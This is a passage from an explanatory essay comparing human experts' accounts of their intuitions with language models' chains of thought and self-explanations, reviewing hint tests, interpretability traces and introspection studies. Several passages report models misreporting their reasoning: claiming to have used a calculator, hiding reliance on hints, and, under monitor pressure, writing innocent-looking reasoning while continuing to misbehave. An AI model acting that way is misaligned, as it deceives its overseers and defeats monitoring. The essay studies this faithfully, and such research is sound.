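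Militello first asked nurses for a case in which their suspicion had proved correct, then for a false alarm and for a case they had missed or mistaken for something else. This is a good design, but she doesn't report whether nurses described different cues in the three kinds of case. She was also surprised to find few differences between the 14 highly experienced nurses and the five with less experience. She suggests that two years of nursing may be enough to learn the strategies. The interviews may also have captured what most nurses know to look for and missed whatever makes the best ones better.

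Before test results arrive, nurses could write down how concerned they are and which signs they have noticed. This would remove hindsight and show how often each sign was a false alarm. To identify which signs cause a nurse's concern, researchers would also have to vary the signs separately, perhaps in simulated cases, and see which changes raise or lower it. The hard part would be simulating a baby's overall look, which some of Militello's nurses mentioned as a cue in its own right.

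### When to trust an intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein studied its successes. When they set out to write about their differences, they found they mostly agreed. They adopted Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory.

If that is right, intuition can be skilled only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Kahneman and Klein think there are probably early signs that a building is about to collapse, or that a baby will soon show obvious symptoms of infection. They trust a trader's feeling about a share much less, because its price should already reflect any public information that could predict its value. An environment can be regular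 and still uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they learn which bets are favourable.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often had a feeling about which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by hand and didn't wash between patients, so he infected them himself and his predictions came true.

They warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. People feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is weak or repetitive, and a mistaken intuition feels the same as a skilled one. Expertise in one task also doesn't guarantee expertise in another. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict temperature and rain better than hail. The predictability of the task and the person's opportunity to learn it are therefore safer guides than her confidence.

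This argument is about where skill can develop. The fire study doesn't show how skilled the officers were, because it didn't measure whether their decisions were correct. Naturalistic researchers usually rely on colleagues' judgments to identify experts. A commander's feedback is also uneven. If a floor collapses after he orders his crew out, he knows he was right to leave. If the crew puts out the fire from outside, he may never find out whether they could have stayed in.

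Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to an expert's choice, not to the expert's explanation of it. Kahneman and Klein write that researchers cannot expect people to explain their decisions accurately, but they value interviews like Crandall's because researchers can use them to infer how an expert decided. Like the radiologist making diagnoses, a nurse can get better at recognizing when a patient is in danger through feedback that does nothing to correct her explanations.

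People can also explain a poor choice accurately, as when a trader follows a worthless rule and can state it exactly. Riley, by contrast, was right about the missile but wrong about the acceleration. A hospital may have good reason to act on an experienced nurse's alarm before she can explain it, but her record of correct alarms won't show whether something irrelevant, such as an anxious parent at the bedside, also alarms her.

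## Reasoning a language model writes before it answers

A nurse who raises an alarm leaves no record of her thinking, so an interviewer has to reconstruct it from what she remembers. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone with access to the text can read it. Developers train some of these, called reasoning models, to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. The text resembles the record that researchers on human expertise lacked, but whether it reflects the causes of the answer depends on how the model uses it.

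### How written reasoning can produce an answer

A model's fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can carry out in a single forward pass. A chain of thought eases this limit by letting later passes build on results already written down. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres. Asked for the perimeter, a model typically writes that 25 + 144 = 169, that the third side is therefore 13, and that the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. By the last sum, the 13 is already in the text, so the model only has to read it.

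But every pass also has access to the original question. A model trained on many triangles of this shape might get 30 from the question alone and still write the same chain of thought.

Researchers can separate the two cases by editing the text. If they change the 13 to 14 and the model then gets 31, it was using the written number. Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023, cutting off the end of a chain of thought or inserting a mistake. According to *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, these edits greatly reduced accuracy on hard sets of questions, especially when the mistake came early. On easy sets they made little difference, even when the researchers removed all the reasoning.

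An answer that stays the same after the reasoning is edited is harder to interpret, because the model may have corrected the mistake the edit introduced. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought that gives a triangle's longest side as 16 but later uses 13 when adding up the sides, without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would have given a total of 33, so the model must have done some of the work outside them.

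Boppana and colleagues reported in 2026 that they could read a model's final answer from its internal activity well before it became apparent in the chain of thought. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) cite this result in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They also found that some models did better on simple synthetic tasks when irrelevant filler, such as a fixed list of animal names, came before the answer. Models can therefore do useful computation that doesn't appear in the text they write. An answer that researchers can detect early may still change, though, much as a chess master may drop her first idea after checking it.

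### Where the likeness to thinking aloud ends

Like a person's concurrent report, a chain of thought comes before the answer and often contains intermediate results. Neither puts every step into words. Amii argues that when people think aloud, their words usually match their thoughts, whereas a model's words may not. The human evidence supports the claim about people, but only for the thoughts they voice.

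The more important difference is that a model loses much of its working memory when it has to answer at once, whereas a person who multiplies 24 by 36 in silence still has the intermediate product, 144, in short-term memory. The model's chain of thought is therefore closer to doing a sum on paper than to muttering. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, published by the evaluation group METR in August 2025, makes this comparison and treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than as the model's story about itself.

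The reasoning a model writes before it answers can be better evidence than speech, because the answer may depend on it. But if the model doesn't need that reasoning, it can write something irrelevant or wrong and still answer correctly.

Training also shapes the text. A reward for correct answers encourages whatever wording helps the model reach them, whether or not that wording accurately shows how it did so. A reward that depends on the reasoning can make the text more misleading. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which the reward took account of what a monitor saw in the chain of thought. The models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. Doctors who think aloud for a researcher may also tidy up what they say, but no one has trained their thinking over many thousands of trials to please the listener.

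### Adding 36 and 59

The best-known comparison of a model's account with its computation comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, added two numbers. They built a stand-in for the model that was easier to interpret, using "features", components that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They traced which features activated which others, then tested their findings by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

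When the model added 36 and 59, it used two parallel paths, neither of which carried a 1. One path estimated the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. The other path dealt only with the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

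The researchers also asked the model for the sum in one word and then asked how it had got 95. Its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer in this conversation too and found that the model had used the same features. The explanation was partly right, since the model does store a fact about what 6 and 9 make, but it did not carry the 1.

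Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. The model is much like a driver who repeats her instructor's words about the clutch but no longer uses it that way.

Barez and colleagues use this case to argue that chains of thought omit the model's real method, but the model wrote no chain of thought here. It answered in one word and gave its account afterwards. If it had written "carried the 1" before answering, those words might have helped produce the answer.

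The evidence for the last-digit path is fairly strong. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model wrote 1998. However, their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured just a small part of the computation, so they could have missed another path.

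They also traced three real chains of thought. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64 and did compute the root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. In the third, the model needed a cosine that it would then multiply by 5. The user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4, so the model divided 4 by 5 internally and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the chain of thought changed to arrive at the new one. The same change did not alter the final answer to the square-root problem.

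The 0.8 was probably a real cause of the final answer, since the model then multiplied it by 5. This chain of thought might therefore have passed an editing test. It was misleading because it presented the 0.8 as the result of a calculation, when the number came from the user's answer. A radiologist who cites thick bronchial walls may mislead in the same way if the referral note led her to see them.

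### Planting a hint

Few researchers can trace a model's internal paths, but anyone who can send it questions can run a hint test, which Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. In one version, as Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team arranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on a new question, even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by up to 36%. The chains of thought never mentioned the pattern, just as shoppers who preferred the rightmost stockings didn't mention position.

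Later versions add an explicit hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the procedure. A researcher asks the model a question without the hint, records the answer, and then asks again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the researcher counts the hint as a cause and checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. The disclosure rate is the share of answer-changing hints that are acknowledged.

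Suppose she puts 500 questions to each of two models. The counts below are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a hint | 500 | 500 |
| Answers that switched to the hinted option | 150 | 10 |
| Switches where the reasoning acknowledged the hint | 60 | 2 |
| Disclosure rate | 60 / 150 = 40% | 2 / 10 = 20% |
| Unacknowledged switches, as a share of all questions | 90 / 500 = 18% | 8 / 500 = 1.6% |

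The disclosure rate excludes questions on which a model ignored the hint, because there was no influence to report. Model A has the better disclosure rate, but someone relying on its reasoning would miss a hidden influence 11 times as often.

Chance can distort the rate too. If Model A would have switched to the hinted option 15 times on a second attempt with no hint, then only about 135 of its 150 switches were due to the hint. If it didn't acknowledge the hint in those 15 cases, its true rate would be 60 out of 135, or 44%.

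The most cited rates come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers. According to Young, they used six kinds of hint and found that when a hint influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When they trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint, the models came to use the hints more but acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

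### What the 2026 measurements show

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, or 70%. The rate varied with the kind of hint and with the model, from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

| What the hint told the model | Cases where it changed the answer | Acknowledged |
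|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 54% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 78% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79% |

The models mentioned hints most often when the hints looked most improper, whereas human participants tended to deny influences that were hard to defend. The models may have been more likely to mention a stolen answer key than a professor's opinion simply because an answer key is an odd thing to find in a question.

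These percentages are imprecise because they depend on the test and the scoring method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one, and Young suspects that his blunter hints, his broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model all contributed. Scoring the same responses differently also changed the results. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged the responses. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of models, raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 68% to 99%. The higher 2026 rates therefore don't show that models have become more likely to acknowledge hints.

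A user who sees only a model's final answer will usually not learn about the hint. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 88% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. He takes this as evidence that models suppress what they know about the hint, but a simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

In ordinary use, a model is more likely to be influenced by a user's emails or files than by a sentence stating the right answer, which it rarely sees. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested this kind of influence with 15 open-weight models. In one scenario, a county board was voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model had information about the user's political views. The information was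 either a plain summary or raw material, such as browsing history, from which the model had to infer the views. It arrived either in the user's message or through a tool, as when a model looks something up.

The researchers required the chain of thought to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user's views, not just mention them. All 15 models met this standard less often when they had to infer the views than when they read a summary, and less often when the information came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

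Gema and colleagues can't be sure that the user's views caused every answer that matched them. They reduced this problem by including only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the information. But answers matched the user's views only 43% to 58% of the time, depending on the condition, so some may have matched by coincidence, in which case there was no influence to disclose in the chain of thought. The consistent ordering across all 15 models is better evidence than any single rate.

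Both sets of 2026 results come from open-weight models, and the leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may behave differently.

### Omitted causes and invented reasons

A chain of thought that leaves out a hint gives an incomplete account of what caused the answer, but everything in it may be true. Suppose a model is undecided between two options until a professor's opinion, given as a hint, leads it to choose one. If it then writes three sound arguments for that option, all of which also influenced it, it has omitted a cause, whereas the model that wrote about using a calculator invented one. A standard hint test gives both the same score because it measures only whether the hint is mentioned.

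*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a reply to Barez and colleagues, argues that treating an unmentioned hint as proof of unfaithfulness would make sense only if a model's internal computation could be read out cleanly as a series of steps. This is a fair defence of the rest of the text, but it doesn't make the whole explanation adequate, because a patient or a regulator may care more about the missing hint than about the arguments around it.

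METR suggests that models left hints out of their written reasoning because the hints in the early tests were so simple that a model could use them in a single forward pass without writing about them. METR's researchers therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, an email contains a riddle about a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8, and a reply says that adding 4 to the solution gives the target answer, 15. The researchers attached the clues to mathematics problems that the model had failed on all ten earlier attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

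Of 21,272 runs in which the model could not have worked out the clue without writing, only three plausibly had a chain of thought that neither showed the working nor mentioned the clue. This is the strongest evidence that written reasoning is informative when a model depends on it.

However, METR's standard is looser than the one in the hint tests. A chain of thought passes if it shows every major step, even if it never mentions that the steps came from a clue. In METR's example, a model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adds 7, as the clue instructed. This passes because the model really used those steps, even though it invented the dream. When the researchers required the chain of thought to acknowledge the clue, models often failed, even on difficult clues.

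METR also gave a second model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue, and tested whether it could detect clue use. It caught 99.3% of such cases and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. The task may have been easier than it sounds, because a correct answer to a very hard problem is suspicious when no proper solution supports it. False alarms would also be a burden if clue use were rare. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, the detector would raise about 38 false alarms for each case it caught.

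Barez and colleagues accept more of this than their title suggests. They require an explanation to be sound, to have steps that affect the answer, and to include all the relevant causes. They doubt that a chain of thought can meet the last requirement, because a model computes along many paths at once and a text can follow only one at a time. But they accept that the text may be part of the computation on complex tasks, and they recommend judging it task by task. They oppose treating it as sufficient evidence of how a model reached its answer, as about a quarter of the 1,000 recent papers they surveyed did. METR's results don't contradict that, because a monitor can catch misconduct from a partial record, whereas a doctor who wants to know why a model chose a diagnosis needs to know which findings mattered and whether anything else did.

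Models may often not need written reasoning for diagnosis either. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active inside the model before it wrote anything, and it suggested disturbed vision, a warning sign of that condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. This was a textbook case, and a harder one might have required written reasoning. But a model that can recognise a disease in a single pass could write almost any plausible reasoning before naming it.

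## Explanations a language model gives of its own choices

Users often ask a chatbot for its reasons after it has answered. If a model immediately names pre-eclampsia and a doctor then asks why, the explanation is a retrospective report and cannot have contributed to the diagnosis. Researchers can test a chain of thought by editing it and seeing whether the answer changes, but to test a retrospective report they must compare it with separate evidence of what the choice depended on.

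### The case that models only imitate explanations

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the reasons a language model gives for its own answer can't be a real explanation. When a user asks for reasons, the model runs again and predicts more text. A real explanation, in his sense, would draw on the training data, parameters or internal activity behind the answer. If the model can't consult these, its reply can't reflect them. The reply has only the form of a justification, and Sarkar calls it an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it describes. His example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real.

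*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) repeats this argument and adds that asking a model for an explanation can change its answer.

Sarkar is right about how models produce explanations, and his description fits the model that claimed to have carried the 1. But his conclusion assumes that a model has no information about how it reached its answer. The forward passes that generate the explanation use the same parameters as those that produced the answer, and they can also access internal results stored from earlier parts of the text. Experiments are needed to determine whether they use this information.

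Sarkar's standard is also stricter than the one people apply to each other. A loan officer who says she would have refused an applicant with a lower income has named a cause, even if she can't explain how her neurons produced the decision. Sarkar notes that people's explanations of their behaviour rarely mention such mechanisms. A model could likewise name the factors that changed its answer without describing its parameters.

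### Asking what would have changed the answer

One way to apply the counterfactual test is to ask a model what would have had to be different for it to choose otherwise. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models this way, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one task, a model predicted whether a patient had heart disease from the patient's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol level. The researchers then asked it to alter the description so that it would have made the opposite prediction. They gave the altered description to the same model in a new conversation to see whether its prediction flipped. In the other tasks, models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 and whether a house cost more than $1.5 million.

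Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so the researchers could collect a model's prediction for every case and find the smallest change that would flip each prediction. They measured changes on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance from one extreme of the data to the other. If the nearest case with the opposite prediction was 0.05 away and the model proposed one 0.21 away, the model's excess was 0.16.

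The models' changes nearly always flipped the prediction, but they were far larger than necessary. o3 succeeded every time, with an average excess of 0.16 for incomes, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When it had to turn a cheaper house into an expensive one, 46% of the time it chose the largest house available (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors), which anyone could have guessed it would call expensive.

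When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would flip the prediction, the models usually made too small a change. On the income task, the share of changes that flipped the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest effective change only 15% of the time.

Herrewijnen and colleagues object to tests of this kind because trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can alter a model's answer, but this sensitivity doesn't explain these failures. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, 91% of the model's unsuccessful changes failed under every wording. The arithmetic wasn't too hard either, since o3 made no mistakes when it had to pick the closest of four cases.

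The models may have failed because they didn't try to predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 chains of thought from a DeepSeek model and found no reasoning about whether a change would flip the model's own answer. The model often wrote instead about the decision boundary of some other model, which it had no way to examine. Instructing it to predict its own answers step by step raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

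The test is demanding because the model must state a threshold. A loan officer may know that income decided a case without knowing whether she would have refused the loan if the applicant had earned £2,000 less. Ericsson and Simon would say that she has no memory to consult, since she never judged the application at that lower income. The results therefore show that these models couldn't state their thresholds accurately, though they might still have been able to identify which factors mattered and roughly how much. But a patient who asks what blood pressure would put him in the low-risk group needs the threshold, and a wrong figure could mislead him.

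### Preferences that nobody would guess

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know how much each factor matters in their choices. They compared reported weights with fitted ones, the same basic method used in the study of people choosing homes and films. Adam Morris, who led that study, helped design these experiments.

The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, mostly with names from fiction, and gave each a different kind of choice between options that differed on five attributes. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed on attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. He chose the condo with the higher weighted sum.

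The researchers then fine-tuned two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, by training them further on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. These examples showed which option the character preferred but did not include the weights.

To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each character, each in a separate conversation, and fitted weights to those choices. The fitted weights correlated with the original random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In other conversations, the models saw two options and had to report how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without stating a choice. These conversations contained none of the models' earlier choices, so the models could not infer the weights from them.

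The table gives the correlations between reported and fitted weights. In the first row, the reported weights come from the models before any of this training, and the fitted weights come from the models after they had learned the preferences.

| Reports compared with fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the characters' preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
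| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

To train the models to report the weights, the researchers showed them the correct weights for 50 characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves. They also tested the models on 100 new characters whose preferences had not been part of any training. To choose a cereal for Jean Valjean, one of these new characters, a model had to infer what he would like.

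The random weights rule out Nisbett and Wilson's explanation for accurate self-reports. A model could not have inferred that Macbeth wanted low ceilings from a general theory of what condo buyers like. The original models had all the general knowledge they needed for such a theory, yet their reports were almost unrelated to the fitted weights.

However, an accurate report need not come from the process that makes the choice. An estate agent who works for an eccentric client learns to pick flats for him and also learns to describe his taste. She could describe it from memory without observing how she picks. Plunkett and colleagues accept that training on choices could likewise have separately taught the models to give matching reports, and they don't claim that the models introspect.

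The results for new characters are weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense about Jean Valjean could guide both the choice and the report. Even the 0.46 and 0.40 could arise this way. Some of the later improvement may also have come from learning to use the scale, for example by giving a negative weight to an attribute that counted against an option.

Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models' accuracy with the best human result, which they put at about 0.80. The figures aren't directly comparable. Morris and colleagues, whose highest average was 0.86, calculated a separate correlation for each person, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled the attributes of all the characters into a single correlation. Unlike the people, the models had also been trained on correct reports.

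### Whether an explanation helps predict the model

Weights can describe a choice between two condos, but most explanations are in ordinary prose. One way to measure how informative these are is simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps someone predict the explainer's answers to related questions. Suppose a model has diagnosed heart disease in a 45-year-old man, and a predictor has to guess its diagnosis for a similar man of 60. The predictor guesses once without the model's explanation of the first diagnosis and once with it. Over many such pairs, the gain is:

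simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

A predictor that is already accurate has little room to improve, so researchers can divide the gain by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = simulatability gain / (1 − accuracy without explanations)

If the predictor is right 80 times out of 100 without explanations and 86 times with them, the gain is 6 percentage points out of a possible 20, so the normalised gain is 30%. It would be 100% if the explanations made every prediction correct, and negative if they made predictions worse.

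Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as diabetes, breast cancer, income and moral dilemmas. The questions in each pair differed in at most two features. The researchers took most pairs from existing data because artificial edits can produce patients who make no medical sense. They used five models as predictors, including some of the 18.

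Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalised gains of 11% to 37%. Averaged across models, the normalised gain was 43% on diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that its principle was not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. If it had followed its stated principle, which would be a respectable justification, it would have continued straight both times.

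Each model answered each question only once, so some of these reversals could be chance. To measure the overall effect of chance, the researchers had two models answer repeatedly. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most common answer to each question would have achieved a normalised gain of 78%. The model's explanations achieved 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

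### Outsiders who explain the same answer

An explanation can help a predictor even if it contains no self-knowledge. For example, any sensible account of why cholesterol matters might improve guesses about a model's diagnoses, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The other model serves as the outsider in this version of the observer comparison.

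| Model family | Normalised gain from its own explanations | Normalised gain from outsiders' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better than outsiders' in all five families. The differences are small but too consistent to be chance. Outsiders' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so another capable model could have written most of what makes a self-explanation useful. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected that, but not the additional 5% to 12% from models' own explanations.

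Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to privileged access, but some of it may have a simpler source. In some conditions, the model gave its explanation before its answer, so the explanation could have shaped the answer. Most of the models could also draw on their own chains of thought, although the Gemma models, which don't write any, still had an advantage of 1.7 points. A model may also weigh evidence in its own consistent way. If Qwen gives cholesterol more weight than other models do, both its diagnoses and its explanations will reflect that.

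An outsider could learn such opinions by studying enough of the model's answers, but these outsiders saw only one question and one answer. The paid observers in Morris and colleagues' study saw all 100 of a person's choices. It is therefore easier for the model to outperform its outsiders than it was for the people in that study to outperform their observers.

Some research on machine introspection does include outside observers like Nisbett and Wilson's, though critics complained in 2026 that it had dropped them altogether. Besides the swapped explanations, Plunkett and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues, in which models trained to predict their own answers did so better than other models could. The results of such comparisons are mixed. Song and colleagues found in 2025 that when models judged language, most of the apparent advantage of self-report came from similarity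 between models. The critics could fairly ask for an outsider who has studied a model as closely as Morris and colleagues' observers studied people.

The complaint applies better to concept injection, in which researchers add a concept's pattern of internal activity to a model's own and ask whether it notices an injected thought. These experiments mainly compare trials with and without an injection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 and some other models could sometimes detect the injection and name the concept. The models also added details, such as calling the thought "overly intense", which Lindsey suspects were embellishments prompted by the question. In a version of the question in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers tell the model that they can inject thoughts and will do so on half of the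 trials.

Concept injection tests whether a model can report a state it is in. The injected concept may not affect any of the model's choices, so reporting it correctly does not show that the model can explain why it made a choice.

### Training models to explain themselves

Plunkett and colleagues' models became more accurate with practice, and other researchers have trained models to explain themselves in other ways. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions with a hint attached, and trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to state whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another company, to predict the same thing about Qwen's answers.

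Qwen was exactly right 83% of the time and Llama 58%. Without the training, Qwen was exactly right only 9% of the time, largely because it seldom predicted that the hint would make a difference. Comparing Qwen with Llama is a stricter test than swapping explanations, because Llama had been trained on many examples of Qwen's behaviour.

The advantage may come from similarity rather than from being the same model. In another task, Li and colleagues trained models to describe what individual features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100, but its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77. Qwen scored 70. A Llama model almost nine times as large scored 64, or 74 after the researchers aligned its internal activity with the smaller model's. A closely related model can apparently explain another as well as that model can explain itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this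 isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, because training changed the explainer but not the model it described.

Asking about the hint reveals the possible cause, but someone who asks a doctor or a model for reasons usually doesn't know which influence to mention. Cheah and colleagues found that a model can be trained to recognise an influence without learning to disclose it. They inserted a word into a question and trained two small models to state whether the word had changed their answer. The correlation between the models' replies and the true effects rose from roughly zero to about 0.55. But when the researchers asked for an ordinary explanation, the models often still wrote that the word had not affected their decision.

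The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward explanations that mentioned the inserted word only when it had changed the answer. Afterwards, mentions correlated with true effects at 0.54 for one model and 0.40 for the other. The improvement hardly carried over to other kinds of influence. For opinions attributed to the user or the user's teacher, the correlation was only 0.18 in one model, and the other showed no transfer. People may also fail to report what influenced them, as the estate agents did when they denied that the listing price had affected them.

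Training also changes how a model behaves, so an explanation that was true at the start may become false. Cheah and colleagues checked only once, before training, which words changed the models' answers. They acknowledge that some of their improvement may have come from the models' decisions shifting towards those earlier results.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether trained explanations go out of date when a model's behaviour changes. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour while penalising changes to that behaviour. The model's behaviour still changed somewhat, so some of the explanations it had learned no longer fitted. In those cases, its new explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on requests it might refuse. Without the penalty, the explanations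 fitted the original behaviour better.

The effect persisted when the researchers took all the training explanations from a Llama model, whose explanations agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than Llama's, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. In another test, the researchers taught Qwen to answer nonsense questions without showing it how to explain those answers. It correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint for 90.5% of these questions.

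These results are hard to explain as imitation, because the model's explanations were closer to the truth than the ones it was trained to copy. Guo and colleagues also replaced parts of the model's internal activity and found that changes that shifted its answers also shifted its explanations, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model they had trained without the penalty. But each model learned to explain only one kind of influence, and the question always named it. Nobody has yet shown that such training teaches a model to identify an unexpected cause on its own.

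### True reports from the wrong source

A self-report can be accurate by coincidence, or because the model learned what to report separately from the process it describes. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) distinguishes accuracy from grounding. A report is grounded if it arises from the process it describes. The paper calls a model whose reports are accurate but not grounded a "correct confabulator". The estate agent who has memorised her client's tastes would be a correct confabulator if she picked his flats in some other way.

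Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with fictional characters on open-weight models, whose internal workings they could examine. Models of every size learned to choose well, but most did not learn to report the new preferences. Two of the smaller models reported weights that tended to be the opposite of those they used. The largest, Qwen3-32B, learned to report its preferences without being trained to, but long after it learned to choose. After 1,000 steps of training, its choices fitted the characters' preferences with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports correlated with the weights fitted to its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

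The researchers think the delay depends on where in the network the model stores its preferences. A preference that enters a forward pass in a late layer may come too late for the parts of the model that turn information into words. Their evidence fits this explanation. Between the early and late stages of training, the preferences moved five or six layers earlier. A smaller model with 40 layers could not report its preferences accurately when the researchers trained all its layers, but it did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

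This resembles what happened to P.S., whose speaking hemisphere had no information about the snow scene. Both P.S. and the models gave reasons even though the information that guided their choices didn't reach the part of the system that produced the explanation.

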